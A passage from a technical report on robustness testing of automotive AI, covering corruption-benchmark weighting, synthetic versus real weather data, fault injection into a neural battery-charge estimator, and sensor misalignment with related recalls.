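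The weights can also reverse a ranking. A second invented detector misses 3% in clear weather, 9% in rain and 20% in fog. Its plain average is 10.7%, better than the first detector's 14%, but its exposure-weighted miss rate of 3.7% is worse. A benchmark with equal weights would rank the second detector higher, even though it would miss more objects in a year of driving.

Even with exposure weighting, the score doesn't measure risk. A driver in fog faces a miss rate of 30%, even if the annual figure is 3%. Missing a pedestrian in the lane is also far more dangerous than missing a car in a parking bay, and the detector may find an object in the next frame that it missed in this one. The weighted figure should be reported alongside the separate results, as an estimate of the overall miss rate.

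Severity levels have the same problem. For lidar fog, Dong and colleagues set the density α to 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre. Visibility is roughly 3/α, so the levels correspond to about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres. The fog score weights the levels equally, so three fifths of the weight goes to fog with at least 150 metres of visibility. A car at 108 km/h cannot stop in time for a stationary vehicle when visibility is 60 metres, but fog that dense is near the top of the scale and has little influence on the score.

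The weights for sensor drift and faults would have to be the share of driving time that cars spend with a sensor in each state, measured across a fleet. Adversarial attacks have no natural frequency to use as a weight, and testing with random noise cannot replace a search for perturbations that make the detector fail.

AP summarizes a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but a car runs its detector at one chosen threshold. An mAP of 61 does not mean that the detector finds 61% of objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes research on detection in bad weather for usually reporting AP instead of results at a threshold that a car would use. A safety engineer needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the car's threshold for each condition.

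### Newer benchmarks and current detectors

KITTI-C and nuScenes-C remain in use. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) evaluates new detectors on both and averages the results over the five severities. Other recent work separates sensor failures from weather more clearly. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) uses one data set for failures such as a dead camera or a lidar with missing beams, and another for weather. In the weather set, simulated fog, rain, snow and sunlight degrade both camera and lidar, while night degrades only the camera. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) also reports sensor corruptions and extreme weather in separate tables.

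Testing with both sensors degraded matters because combining them loses much of its advantage when both give poor data. Dong and colleagues found that camera-lidar detectors did better than lidar-only ones when only the lidar data were noisy, but worse on KITTI-C when snow or rain affected both sensors. According to *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026), existing methods simulate corruption in either the lidar or the camera. Its own tests add snow, fog and motion blur to both at once.

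*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests detectors on a mixture of six corruptions, with one degraded copy of each frame, and reports a single AP for the whole mixture. That figure doesn't show whether a detector failed on one corruption or lost a little accuracy on all six. The paper also trains its proposed detector on frames with the same six corruptions at the same severity, which Hendrycks and Dietterich advised against. A good result therefore shows that the detector has learned to handle those six corruptions, but it is much weaker evidence that the detector can handle others.

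It is hard to say how much better current detectors are than those of 2023. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network* reports that its own detector performed best on every lidar scene corruption tested and had a particular advantage under severe sensor degradation, such as a lidar reduced to one beam. These results come from the detector's developers and apply to the rivals and corruptions they chose. The finding that the way a detector combines its sensors matters has broader support. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) cites it from *MultiCorrupt* (2024), a benchmark that tests camera-lidar detectors under ten kinds of degradation.

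*Repair Before You Fuse* also explains why published scores cannot be combined into a single ranking. Benchmarks differ in how they create corruptions, in their severity levels, in the trained versions of the detectors and in the evaluation software. The paper therefore treats published results as context and bases its claims on its own detector runs. Severity labels are also misleading, since severity 3 is the most extreme level in *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), which follows *MultiCorrupt*, but the middle one in nuScenes-C.

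### Separate thresholds in the ISO draft

The December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, requires testers to set thresholds before the assessment and to justify them. It also requires them to test perturbations both separately and in combination. If testers divide the domain into parts, each part must meet its own threshold, and they must justify the division so that it does not skew the result.

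BEVFusion's scores show the difference between limiting a detector's average loss and limiting its loss on each corruption. Suppose a developer had decided in advance that a detector may lose at most 12% of its clean score, a limit invented for this example. BEVFusion's average loss of 10.8% would pass. If the limit applied to each corruption separately, BEVFusion would fail on five: fog, moving objects, faulty motion correction, a narrowed lidar view and stuck or delayed data. The developer would then know where to start work. Setting the limit in advance matters because a developer who had already seen the 10.8% average might choose 12% so that the detector passed.

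One of the draft's criteria counts a system as robust if its performance drop stays below the threshold, which favours detectors that were mediocre to begin with. In synthetic snow on nuScenes-C, the lidar detector SSN loses only 0.3 points and CenterPoint loses 3.4, but CenterPoint still scores higher, at 55.90 against 46.38. The criterion should therefore also set a minimum score under corruption.

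Twenty-seven corruptions form 351 pairs at a single severity, and many of them make little sense, so choosing which to test takes judgement. An engineer can start with conditions that occur together, such as fog and darkness, or that affect several sensors at once. Dong and colleagues tested one such case by adding noise to the camera and lidar data together. Focals Conv then did worse than lidar-only detectors, which camera noise cannot affect. Testing the two kinds of noise separately would not have revealed this result.

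The standard is not yet published. ISO closed voting on the draft on 28 April 2026 and has since registered a final draft for formal approval, the stage before publication. The final wording may differ from the December text.

### How well synthetic weather predicts real weather

ISO's draft distinguishes two kinds of test data. In the first, every normal recording has a counterpart that differs only in the condition under test. Synthetic fog provides such pairs, since the street and the traffic stay the same, but the fog is artificial. The second kind consists of two separate sets, such as recordings from clear and foggy days. The fog is real, but the streets, the traffic and sometimes the sensors also differ. Dong and colleagues chose synthetic data partly to avoid these differences, and *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) is about separating weather from such confounding factors in lidar detection.

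An early benchmark for 2D detection, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), reported that improvements on synthetic corruptions went along with greater robustness to real rain, snow and fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined this relationship more closely in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They tested many models that assign each pixel in a camera image to a class, such as road or person, all trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They compared the models' scores on synthetically degraded Cityscapes images with their scores on ACDC, a dataset of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

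The mean over all 15 synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the real results, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For individual conditions, the correlations varied widely:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Based on the squared correlation, a linear prediction accounts for about 75% of the differences between models for snow and 12% for fog. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall but not for every condition. The fog figure matters more than the overall result to someone who has to show that a car is safe in fog.

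It is odd that synthetic frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the image, predicts real fog better than synthetic fog does. The fog in this set is a random cloud pattern. Real fog thickens with distance, as in the Koschmieder model, which some other data sets use:

I = J · e^(−βd) + L · (1 − e^(−βd))

Here J is the brightness of an object in clear air, L the brightness of the fog, β the fog's density and d the distance to the object. A distant car fades into grey while a nearby one keeps most of its contrast. A cloud pattern that ignores d can obscure the nearby car and leave the distant one visible. The camera fog of Dong and colleagues has a similar weakness because it includes a grey layer of uniform opacity over the whole image, although their lidar fog follows a physical model.

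Even a high correlation would only help to rank models, because it does not show that the scores match. Dong and colleagues compared detectors' scores in synthetic rain with their scores on the recordings that nuScenes labels as rainy. BEVFusion's scores were fairly close, at 66.13 in synthetic rain and 68.71 in real rain. The camera-only detector BEVFormer scored 24.97 in synthetic rain and 43.95 in real rain. The real rain may have been lighter, but anyone using the synthetic figure would have greatly overestimated the effect of rain on BEVFormer. The order of the detectors was largely the same in both tests.

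The benchmark underestimates how much night driving degrades detection, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. It has no night corruption, and the closest substitute is camera noise, under which BEVFusion scores at least 64.30. On real recordings, BEVFusion scores 67.50 by day and 39.47 at night. Night scenes also contain different traffic, so darkness may not explain the whole gap. Even so, night lowers the score more than 25 of the benchmark's 27 corruptions do.

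Training experiments offer indirect evidence of how closely simulated snow matches real snow in lidar data. If the two were equivalent, a detector trained on simulated snow should do as well on real snowy roads as one trained on real snow. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested this with 2,500 real frames of snow and rain. A simulation that learned the strength of laser returns from real data worked better than one based purely on physics, but detectors trained only on real bad-weather data still did best. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) also found real snow data the most valuable, although adding simulated snow helped. *WILD SAM* (2026) reports some benefit from simulated weather and a larger one from methods that also use real recordings.

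*FogDrive* (2026), a fully simulated data set with three calibrated fog densities, advises users to validate any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog. Finding enough real measurements is difficult. Foggy Driving, a set of real photographs, has only 101 images. By the rule of three, a detector that made no mistakes on them could still have a failure rate of about 3%. DENSE, collected over more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe, has about 12,000 samples, including real fog with visibility between 20 and 100 metres. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses it to check results from KITTI-C's synthetic weather. DENSE also has 1,500 samples from a fog chamber, where testers can control the conditions while the sensors record real droplets.

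## Faulty and drifting sensors in an AI battery-charge estimator

Only three of the 27 corruptions in Dong and colleagues' benchmark clearly represent a drifting or faulty sensor. Such sensors are easier to study in a battery, where the model has only three input signals: voltage, current and temperature. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a case study from the Swedish research institute RISE, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) feed corrupted signals to a neural network that estimates an electric car's battery charge.

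Engineers call this quantity the state of charge and express it as a percentage of the battery's capacity. No sensor measures it directly. A conventional estimator counts the charge flowing in and out, then corrects the count using the battery's resting voltage or a physical model. A neural network learns from recorded drives how the three signals relate to the state of charge.

The experiment by Skoglund and colleagues is a test of sensor faults in this report's terms, although they call it a test of resilience to "input variance". Their label could lead a reader of a safety case to take the result as evidence about cold weather or unusual driving, neither of which the experiment varied.

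### The hazard and the monitor

Underestimating a battery's charge is more dangerous than overestimating it. A car that overestimates its charge may run out of power on the road, but one that underestimates it can keep charging after the battery is full. Overcharging heats the cells, decomposes the electrolyte and in extreme cases starts thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up reactions that release more heat. Skoglund and colleagues link underestimation to the most severe hazard in the case study, battery gas entering the passenger compartment.

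Nobody can inspect a trained network and confirm that it will never make this error. Skoglund and colleagues therefore add a simpler, conventional monitor that reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's output to prevent thermal runaway. Developers can then assign the strictest requirements to the monitor and assess it with the established methods of ISO 26262, while following the ISO/PAS 8800 process for the network.

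This arrangement frees the network from safety requirements only if the monitor can intervene in every type of network failure. The monitor can't do that here. If the estimate freezes at 60% during a drive, for example, voltage and temperature may stay in their safe ranges, in which case the monitor would not intervene. The network must therefore still meet some of the safety requirements.

To divide them, Skoglund and colleagues start from the typical sensor failure modes in ISO 26262-5, the part of the standard on hardware. They apply these modes to the estimator as a whole because the rest of the car uses its output like a sensor reading. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) supports this approach, arguing that any fault in a learned component produces a wrong output for some input, so the existing failure analysis still applies. The table lists the four failure modes with invented examples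 for a cell's voltage signal.

| Failure mode | Example | Duty that stays with the AI part |
|---|---|---|
| Out of range | 7 V from a cell that never exceeds 4.2 V | Checking the range of the inputs |
| Offset | Every reading is 20 mV too low | Comparing outputs with known test patterns |
| Stuck within the valid range | 3.70 V throughout a drive | Test patterns, and monitoring during operation |
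| Oscillation | Swings between 3.6 and 3.8 V at a steady load | Monitoring during operation |

Offsets deserve particular attention because the readings still look plausible. Texas Instruments' *Failure Mode Distribution (FMD)* (2021) estimates that, for the chip in one of its automotive temperature sensors, 20% of random failures are offsets outside the specification and another 25% are gain errors, which make readings wrong by a constant factor. These estimates rest partly on engineering judgement and exclude failures from misuse and overstress.

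The conventional measures in the case study include comparing redundant signals and checking whether different sensors agree. *Calculation of Failure Detection Probability on Safety Mechanisms of Correlated Sensor Signals* describes the simplest version, in which two signal paths measure the same quantity and the system reports an error if they differ too much. The allowed difference has to cover the normal variation between two healthy sensors, so the check misses a small offset. Two sensors of the same type and age may also drift in the same direction, so the difference between them hardly changes.

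### Injecting stuck bits

*Fault injection* means deliberately inserting faults to see how a system responds. Engineers can do this in hardware, as in *A Method to Simultaneously Detect the Current Sensor Fault*, where the experimenters added a voltage at a current sensor's output pins 2,500 seconds into a battery test, which shifted the measured current by −20 A. Skoglund and colleagues instead altered recorded data before running the network. Altering data is cheaper and easy to repeat, but it leaves out the sensor's electronics and wiring.

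The network comes from *Li-Ion Batteries State-of-Charge Estimation Using Deep LSTM* (Wong, Bosello and colleagues, 2021). An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, processes a sequence of readings and carries information from one step to the next. This one takes windows of 300 steps, about 30 seconds of data, and makes one estimate from each window alone. Software scales each input to a range from 0 to 1 before it reaches the network.

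Wong and colleagues trained the network on discharge data at 0, 10 and 25°C. It was most accurate at 25°C, where its estimates differed from the true charge by 1.17 percentage points on average, compared with 1.69 at 0°C. This comparison measures input variance. Skoglund and colleagues used 25°C data for their experiment.

The researchers set a single bit of one input permanently to 0 ("stuck-at-0") or 1 ("stuck-at-1") from the start of a discharge cycle. They tested bits 3 to 64 of three inputs with both fault types, which makes 62 × 3 × 2 = 372 combinations. For each, they compared the network's estimates with its estimates from the uncorrupted data. Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current faults and then temperature faults.

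The effect of a stuck bit depends largely on how the computer stores numbers. A 64-bit floating-point number has a sign (bit 1), an exponent (bits 2 to 12) that sets its order of magnitude, and a significand (bits 13 to 64) that holds its digits. For values from 0.5 up to 1, bits 3 to 11 are already 1, so a stuck-at-1 fault in any of them changes nothing. Bit 12 is 0, and forcing it to 1 doubles the value, so 0.7 becomes 1.4. For values from 0.25 up to 0.5, bit 12 is 1 but bit 11 is 0, and forcing bit 11 to 1 turns 0.4 into 1.6.

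A fault can therefore stay dormant. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, the estimate had large errors only after the charge fell below about 44%. A test that stopped at half charge would have missed them. For temperature, a fault in bit 12 caused the largest errors, at charges below 32.9%, although the temperature signal stayed close to 1 throughout. The network's sensitivity to temperature errors apparently depends on the battery's charge.

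A stuck-at-0 fault in any of bits 3 to 9 divides the value by at least 256, leaving it close to zero. These faults changed temperature readings the most, because temperature stayed near 1 throughout the discharge while voltage and current fell below 0.5. Yet the temperature faults, the largest in the data, had the smallest effect on the estimate.

Skoglund and colleagues suggest that the network gives its inputs different internal weights, which are hard to read off. The training data may also play a part. If the bottom of the temperature scale corresponds to the coldest recordings, a value near zero is normal for a cold cell, and the training data include cold cells. Either way, an engineer can't rank sensors by how wrong their data are and has to measure the effect on the output.

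Trying every fault was feasible because the system is small, but testing every pair of these faults would take almost 69,000 runs. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes exhaustive fault injection as too resource-intensive for complex automotive chips and proposes an algorithm that learns which fault to inject next. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that DriveFI, an earlier tool for driving software, uses Bayesian statistics to find safety-critical faults faster.

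### How far the experiment carries

The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a single corrupted bit can greatly distort this network's estimate, and that the damage depends on the input, the bit and the charge level. Voltage is plausibly a prominent source of error in other estimators too. *Comparative Analysis of Control Observer-Based Methods for State Estimation of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2024) found that voltage errors also affect conventional estimators based on a circuit model of the battery, because they constantly compare their predictions with the measured voltage.

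A stuck bit differs from the stuck signal in ISO's list, which stays at one value while the true quantity changes. If one bit is stuck, the other 63 keep changing, so the reading usually does too. The fault also occurs after the scaling step, so it resembles a defective memory cell in the computer more than a defective sensor.

The faults that cause the largest errors would also be among the easiest to catch. For any scaled value from 0.25 up to 1, a stuck-at-1 fault that changes the exponent gives a result of 1 or more, and a range check in front of the network could reject nearly all such readings. A stuck-at-0 fault in the upper exponent bits produces an almost flat line near zero, which a check for frozen signals would find, but an offset of a few millivolts passes both checks.

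The experiment's closest approximation to such an offset is a stuck bit in the significand. An error in bit 20 changes scaled values above 0.5 by about 0.002, or about 3 mV if the scale spans 1.7 volts. Unlike a drifted sensor, which is wrong at every step, a stuck bit has the correct value about half the time.

The error measures, root mean square error (RMSE) and absolute deviation, also don't show whether an estimate is too low or too high. Only an estimate that is too low leads to the hazard Skoglund and colleagues want to prevent. Stuck-at-0 faults in the voltage would be the first to check, since they can only lower the reading, and a low voltage usually indicates a low charge. The data also don't cover charging, which is when the hazard arises. Skoglund and colleagues expect the results to be illustrative for charging as well, and point out that an estimate that is too low at the end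 of a discharge is already a problem when charging begins.

They also did not test the monitor, which they leave to future work. A monitor that reads the original voltage would not detect a stuck bit in the network's scaled copy. It would have to detect an implausible estimate or wait until the battery approached a limit. A fault in the voltage sensor itself could be worse if the network and the monitor share that sensor. A reading 50 mV too low would tend to lower the network's estimate, and the monitor would read 4.20 V when the cell was at 4.25 V. Tesla's camera monitor has the same weakness in fog.

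Engineers sometimes call fault injection "attack injection" when they use it to study security. But the 372 faults are a fixed list, so they do not replace a search for adversarial perturbations. *Generating imperceptible adversarial examples via low-frequency aware transfer attacks* treats such perturbations as a threat to battery management systems.

### A small offset in charge counting

Gradual drift is missing from the experiment, and conventional charge counting shows how much damage a small error can do if it persists. A charge counter adds up the measured current and divides by the battery's capacity, Q. If every current reading is wrong by a constant offset b, the error in the state of charge after time t is

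error = b·t / Q.

In a battery with a capacity of 3 ampere-hours (Ah), a current-sensor offset of 0.1 A leads to an error of 0.1 A × 3 h / 3 Ah = 10% after three hours. An offset that overstates the discharge current or understates the charging current makes the charge estimate too low, which is the dangerous direction.

Random noise of the same size does far less harm, because positive and negative errors largely cancel. *A Critical Look at Coulomb Counting* (2021) shows that the variance of the resulting error grows in proportion to time, so the typical error grows only with the square root of time. With ten readings a second and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 A, the typical error would be about 0.03% after three hours. A test that adds only zero-mean noise to the current would therefore show almost nothing about drift.

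If the offset b rises steadily from zero to 0.1 A over the three hours, the error is 5%, half as large as with a constant 0.1 A offset. Real drift is usually much slower, so the offset is practically constant during one drive. The counter's error then depends on how large the offset has become and how long ago the system last corrected the count, for example at a full charge.

*Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (2015) attributes sensor offsets to ageing or calibration errors. *Effect of State of Charge Uncertainty on Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2022) includes drift in its model of the current sensor but assumes that voltage errors average to zero, because engineers can calibrate out a known bias. That assumption is reasonable just after calibration, but any later drift is unknown until someone measures it.

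### Offset tests of learned estimators

The RISE network does not carry an error forward in this way, because each estimate uses only its own 30-second window. Even if the network counted charge within the window, an offset of 0.1 A would add up to only 0.03% of a 3 Ah cell. A current offset can still distort its estimates, because a battery's voltage drops under load and a given voltage therefore corresponds to different charge levels at different currents. With an internal resistance of 0.03 ohms, an offset of 0.1 A has about the same effect as a voltage error of 3 mV. At the same charge and load, the effect would be the same after three hours as after one minute.

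Results from similar estimators are fairly encouraging for small errors. In *Robust xEV Battery State-of-Charge Estimator Design Using a Feedforward Deep Neural Network* (2020), Vidal, Kollmeyer and colleagues added errors of up to ±4 mV, ±110 mA and ±5°C to their training data to match the sensors in commercially available electric and hybrid cars. The network reached an RMSE of 1%.

*Toward Enhanced State of Charge Estimation of Lithium-ion Batteries* tested another learned estimator with biased inputs and reported RMSEs of 0.59% to 0.84%, although the largest single errors were 3.25% to 4.67%. On its two driving cycles, random noise led to a larger RMSE than bias did. In a charge counter, bias would lead to a larger RMSE than noise of equal size, but the comparison depends on how much of each the experimenters added.

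Some networks also take their own previous estimate as an input, so an error in one estimate can carry over into the next. *Feedforward and NARX Neural Network Battery State of Charge Estimation* (Vieira, Kollmeyer and colleagues, 2023) compared such a network with one without feedback, using data for a Tesla Model 3. The feedback network had substantially lower errors, even with a significant offset in the current sensor. *Robust Data-Driven Battery State of Charge Estimation for Hybrid Electric Vehicles* (Feraco, Anselma and colleagues, 2022) also examined current-sensor offsets in a feedback network. *Analysis and Diagnosis of the Effect of Voltage and Current Sensor Faults* (Hwang, Lee and Lee, 2024) trained several types of model on normal data only, then tested them on faulty voltage and current signals, including signals with an added bias. This is stricter than testing models on errors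 like those in their training data.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An adaptive estimation approach based on fisher information*, ran a much harder test on a lithium iron phosphate cell, whose voltage barely changes over much of its charge range. In the flattest part, a difference of one millivolt can correspond to 20 percentage points of charge. The test kept the cell between 20% and 80% charge for about 24 hours and added a constant current bias of −0.05 A. Over that time, a pure charge counter for a 1.2 Ah cell would accumulate an error of 0.05 × 24 / 1.2 = 100%.

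Under this bias, the RMSE was 8.19% for an LSTM and 9.58% for a transformer, another type of neural network. A Kalman filter, a conventional method that combines charge counting with a battery model, had an RMSE of 15.44%, up from 6.69% without the bias. The estimator that Shi and colleagues developed had an RMSE of 2.99%. They built each network both with and without charge counting, and they do not specify in their conclusion which version the figures describe. The version matters because only the one with charge counting carries the bias from one window to the next. The bias also pushed the Kalman filter towards overestimating the charge, so a test for the overcharging hazard would have to repeat the experiment with a bias of the opposite sign.

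### A ramp test for the network and its monitor

None of these studies appears to increase an offset gradually, as happens when a sensor drifts. For the RISE network, a tester could start with a fixed set of drives and charging sessions at several temperatures, using a laboratory instrument to measure the true charge. The tester would then add an offset to one input, increase it in small steps and record the signed error at each step. Repeating this in both directions, for each input and for gain errors, would give the curve R(θ) for each kind of drift.

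The sensor errors used in testing should increase in steps beyond those in the training data, since a network that handles a 4 mV error may fail at 12 mV. For voltage, 30 mV would be a reasonable upper limit. *Bias-Compensated State of Charge and State of Health Joint Estimation* (2024) tests a conventional estimator with offsets of 10 and 30 mV and describes 30 mV as far more than is common in practice.

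Constant offsets are enough to test the network alone, because slow drift hardly changes within a 30-second window. The monitor and any feedback network need to be tested with an actual ramp, because their response can depend on earlier readings. For example, a check that reports any jump of more than 10 mV will catch a sudden 20 mV fault but miss one that builds up over a year. *Bias-Compensated State of Charge and State of Health Joint Estimation* also changes the bias during operation, and its estimator remained accurate, but the change was sudden rather than gradual.

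Suppose a voltage offset of 12 mV makes the network's estimate unacceptably low, and the voltage sensor drifts by 2 mV a year. The car would then have to detect the offset or recalibrate the sensor within six years, and sooner if the current sensor also drifts.

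## Cameras, radars and lidars that slip out of alignment

Cameras, radars and lidars can physically move as well as drift in their readings. The driving software locates an object by combining a sensor's reading with stored values for the sensor's position and angle. If the sensor has moved and no longer matches those values, the software calculates the wrong location for the object, even if the image is sharp.

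### What calibration fixes and what changes it

Calibration determines these stored values. *A Computationally Aware Multi Objective Framework for Camera LiDAR Calibration* (2025) describes the alignment between a camera and a lidar with six numbers: three distances and three angles. The angles are yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tilting up or down) and roll (leaning sideways). A camera also needs values for its lens. *Generalizable Target-Less Joint Intrinsic-Extrinsic Camera-LiDAR Calibration using Deep Pixel-Point Correspondences* (2026) estimates the focal length, the optical centre of the image and the lens distortion together with the alignment. The sensors need a common clock too, because the software has to combine measurements from the same moment.

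*Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) attributes drift in real vehicles to vibration, repeated heating and cooling, and mounting tolerances. *RLCNet* (2025), a paper on calibrating lidar, radar and camera together, adds minor collisions. Brackets and adhesives also age, and a repair can move a sensor within minutes. A knock or a careless repair is closer to a sensor fault than to drift because the change is sudden, but it leaves the same kind of constant error as drift, so one test can cover both.

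### One degree at 50 metres

A yaw error of angle ψ moves an object at distance d sideways by

d · tan(ψ).

A sensor that turns one degree to the side misplaces an object 50 metres away by 50 × 0.0175 = 0.87 metres, about a quarter of a 3.5-metre lane. A pedestrian on the kerb can then appear to be in the road, or one in the road can appear to be on the kerb. The error grows with distance, so the same car may still park without trouble. If the sensor instead slips sideways by 5 cm without turning, every object appears 5 cm out of place, whether it is near or far.

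Pitch errors can be worse for a camera that estimates distance from the point where an object meets the road. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and the object is 50 metres away, that point is 1.7 degrees below the horizon. A one-degree pitch error would make the software calculate a distance of about 32 or 120 metres, depending on the direction of the error.

In a system that combines camera and lidar, the two sensors must also be aligned with each other. If the camera has a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a horizontal misalignment of one degree shifts the lidar points by about 21 pixels near the centre of the image. A pedestrian half a metre wide at 50 metres covers only 12 pixels, so the lidar points from the pedestrian would land entirely on the background. *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that a detector that starts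 from lidar points is highly sensitive to misalignment because of this mismatch.

Timing errors between sensors have an effect similar to misalignment on anything that moves. *FGSCalib* (2026) uses recordings from a stationary rig without a hardware trigger, in which the camera image and lidar sweep were a median of 11 milliseconds apart and at most 103. A car approaching at 30 m/s covers 0.33 metres in 11 milliseconds and 3.1 metres in 103. On a car turning at 20 degrees per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds between the sensors acts like a yaw error of two degrees.

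### Measured losses in detectors

Small camera errors reduce detectors' accuracy less than this geometry might suggest. In *MambaFusion*, Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) shifted and rotated the camera positions assumed by a camera-lidar detector while leaving the lidar unchanged. They report the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in an object's position, size, orientation and speed. They also tested a version with a module that learns to align the two sensors' data.

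*FastBEVFusion* (Sanitz, Gülsoylu and colleagues, 2026) tests a faster detector with random noise added to its camera alignment, but does not state how much noise. It compares a version of the detector trained on such noise with one trained without it. The mAP and NDS labels in these results appear to be swapped, judging by the paper's main results, so the table below switches them back.

| Detector | Alignment error | Score without error | Score with error | Relative loss |
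|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaFusion, early version without alignment module | 0.5° and 5 cm | 73.2 NDS | 70.8 NDS | 3.3% |
| Same | 1.0° and 10 cm | 73.2 NDS | 67.9 NDS | 7.2% |
| Same, with alignment module | 0.5° and 5 cm | 74.8 NDS | 73.4 NDS | 1.9% |
| Same, with alignment module | 1.0° and 10 cm | 74.8 NDS | 71.6 NDS | 4.3% |
| FastBEVFusion, not trained on noise | Not stated | 62.0 mAP | 58.2 mAP | 6.1% |
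| FastBEVFusion, trained on noise | Not stated | 63.4 mAP | 61.8 mAP | 2.5% |

The losses are small partly because neither experiment moved the lidar, which still measures where objects are. If the lidar turned by one degree relative to the car, the car would place an object 50 metres away 0.87 metres to the side of its true position, even if the detector drew a perfect box around it. A benchmark that measures positions relative to the lidar would not register this error.

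Rotation and position errors increase together in the MambaFusion test, so it does not show how much each contributes. At 50 metres, a one-degree rotation error displaces a point almost nine times as far as a 10 cm position error, so rotation probably contributes more for distant objects.

Timing errors can do much more damage. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that delaying the lidar by a single frame reduced mAP by up to 88.5%. That figure is the worst case from a study of deliberate attacks, but a faulty clock could produce the same delay. *AsyncBEV* (2026) found that two camera-lidar detectors performed much worse when the delay reached 0.5 seconds. Training on delayed data helped one detector more than the other.

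### Three recalls

In July 2023 Tesla recalled 1,337 cars because the pitch of their forward-facing cameras might be out of specification. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-489* (2023), the misalignment could make automatic emergency braking, collision warning and lane-keeping assistance unavailable "without alerting the driver". Tesla estimated that 80% of the cars had the defect. It had found 83 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related, but knew of no crashes.

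Tesla identified the affected cars partly from pitch angles recorded on board, so the cars already held much of the information needed for a warning. Tesla's *Forward-Facing Camera Pitch Adjustment* lists a time of less than 20 minutes for inspection and adjustment. Tesla also narrowed the range of angles it accepts at the factory. The recall report gives no cause, but this change suggests that at least some of the problem began at the factory.

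Ford's calibration equipment caused a similar problem on 209 Escapes, because the board used to calibrate the cruise-control radar was in the wrong position. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-440* (2024) warns that the car could mistake an overhead object for one in its path and slow down unexpectedly. It could also fail to brake in an emergency, because that function needs confirmation from both radar and camera. The driver would get no warning. Ford found the problem because many cars failed the factory's alignment check, but others may have passed it incorrectly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V440* (2026) shows that Ford had repaired 184 of the 209 cars by April 2026, about 21 months after it began notifying owners.

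In the third case, Altec, a maker of utility trucks, moved the front radar on 55 vehicles to install a bumper and did not recalibrate the braking system. An audit discovered this in June 2026, although production dates for the affected trucks go back to December 2019. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V541* (2026) mentions only that indicator lights "might" display a warning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V247* (2026) describes an earlier recall, made because Altec had installed radars 180 degrees from their intended orientation. A mechanic can see a 180-degree error but probably not a one-degree error.

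### Raising the error step by step

A drift test has to find the error at which performance becomes unacceptable and the error at which the car reliably reacts. As in the ramp test for the battery, the tester raises one error in small steps, in both directions. At each step, the tester records the failure rate R(θ), whether and how quickly the monitor alerts the driver, and any correction self-calibration makes. The first series should run with self-calibration off, because its corrections could hide the detector's own limit.

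The error must stay constant throughout each drive, because tracking software can average out much of an error that changes randomly from frame to frame. Most steps need only a change to the stored calibration values. A few should use a sensor that someone has physically turned, because a turned camera also records a different part of the street through a different part of the windscreen.

The figures in this example are invented. The detector may miss at most 2% of pedestrians at 40 to 50 metres, and the monitor counts as reliable if it alerts at least 95% of affected drivers within a week.

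| Yaw error | Pedestrians missed | Drivers alerted within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.25° | 1.1% | 1% |
| 0.5° | 1.7% | 4% |
| 0.75° | 2.8% | 20% |
| 1.0° | 5.0% | 60% |
| 1.25° | 9.0% | 96% |

The largest tested misalignment at which the detector meets its requirement is 0.5 degrees, and the smallest at which the monitor is reliable is 1.25 degrees. Errors between these values are dangerous because they are large enough to cause harm but too small for the monitor to detect reliably. Testing in smaller steps would locate the ends of this range more precisely. Testing the detector alone would miss the problem, as would testing the monitor only at two degrees.

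A more tolerant detector raises the lower end of the range. Suppose a developer allows a loss of three NDS points, another invented limit. Interpolation between the results of Narayanan and colleagues suggests that the detector without the alignment module reaches this limit at about 0.6 degrees, and the detector with the module at about 0.94 degrees. The upper end can be lowered with a more sensitive monitor, but such a monitor usually raises more false alarms.

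In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) propose a monitor of this kind. It only classifies the camera and lidar as calibrated or miscalibrated, which takes less computing power than calculating the correct alignment. The developer still has to decide how large an error counts as miscalibrated. If the monitor was trained on errors of several degrees, high accuracy on similar errors would be weak evidence that it can detect an error of 0.75 degrees.

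### From a drift rate to an inspection interval

With a drift rate measured on cars in service, a manufacturer can turn the detector's limit into an inspection interval. The longest safe time between inspections is

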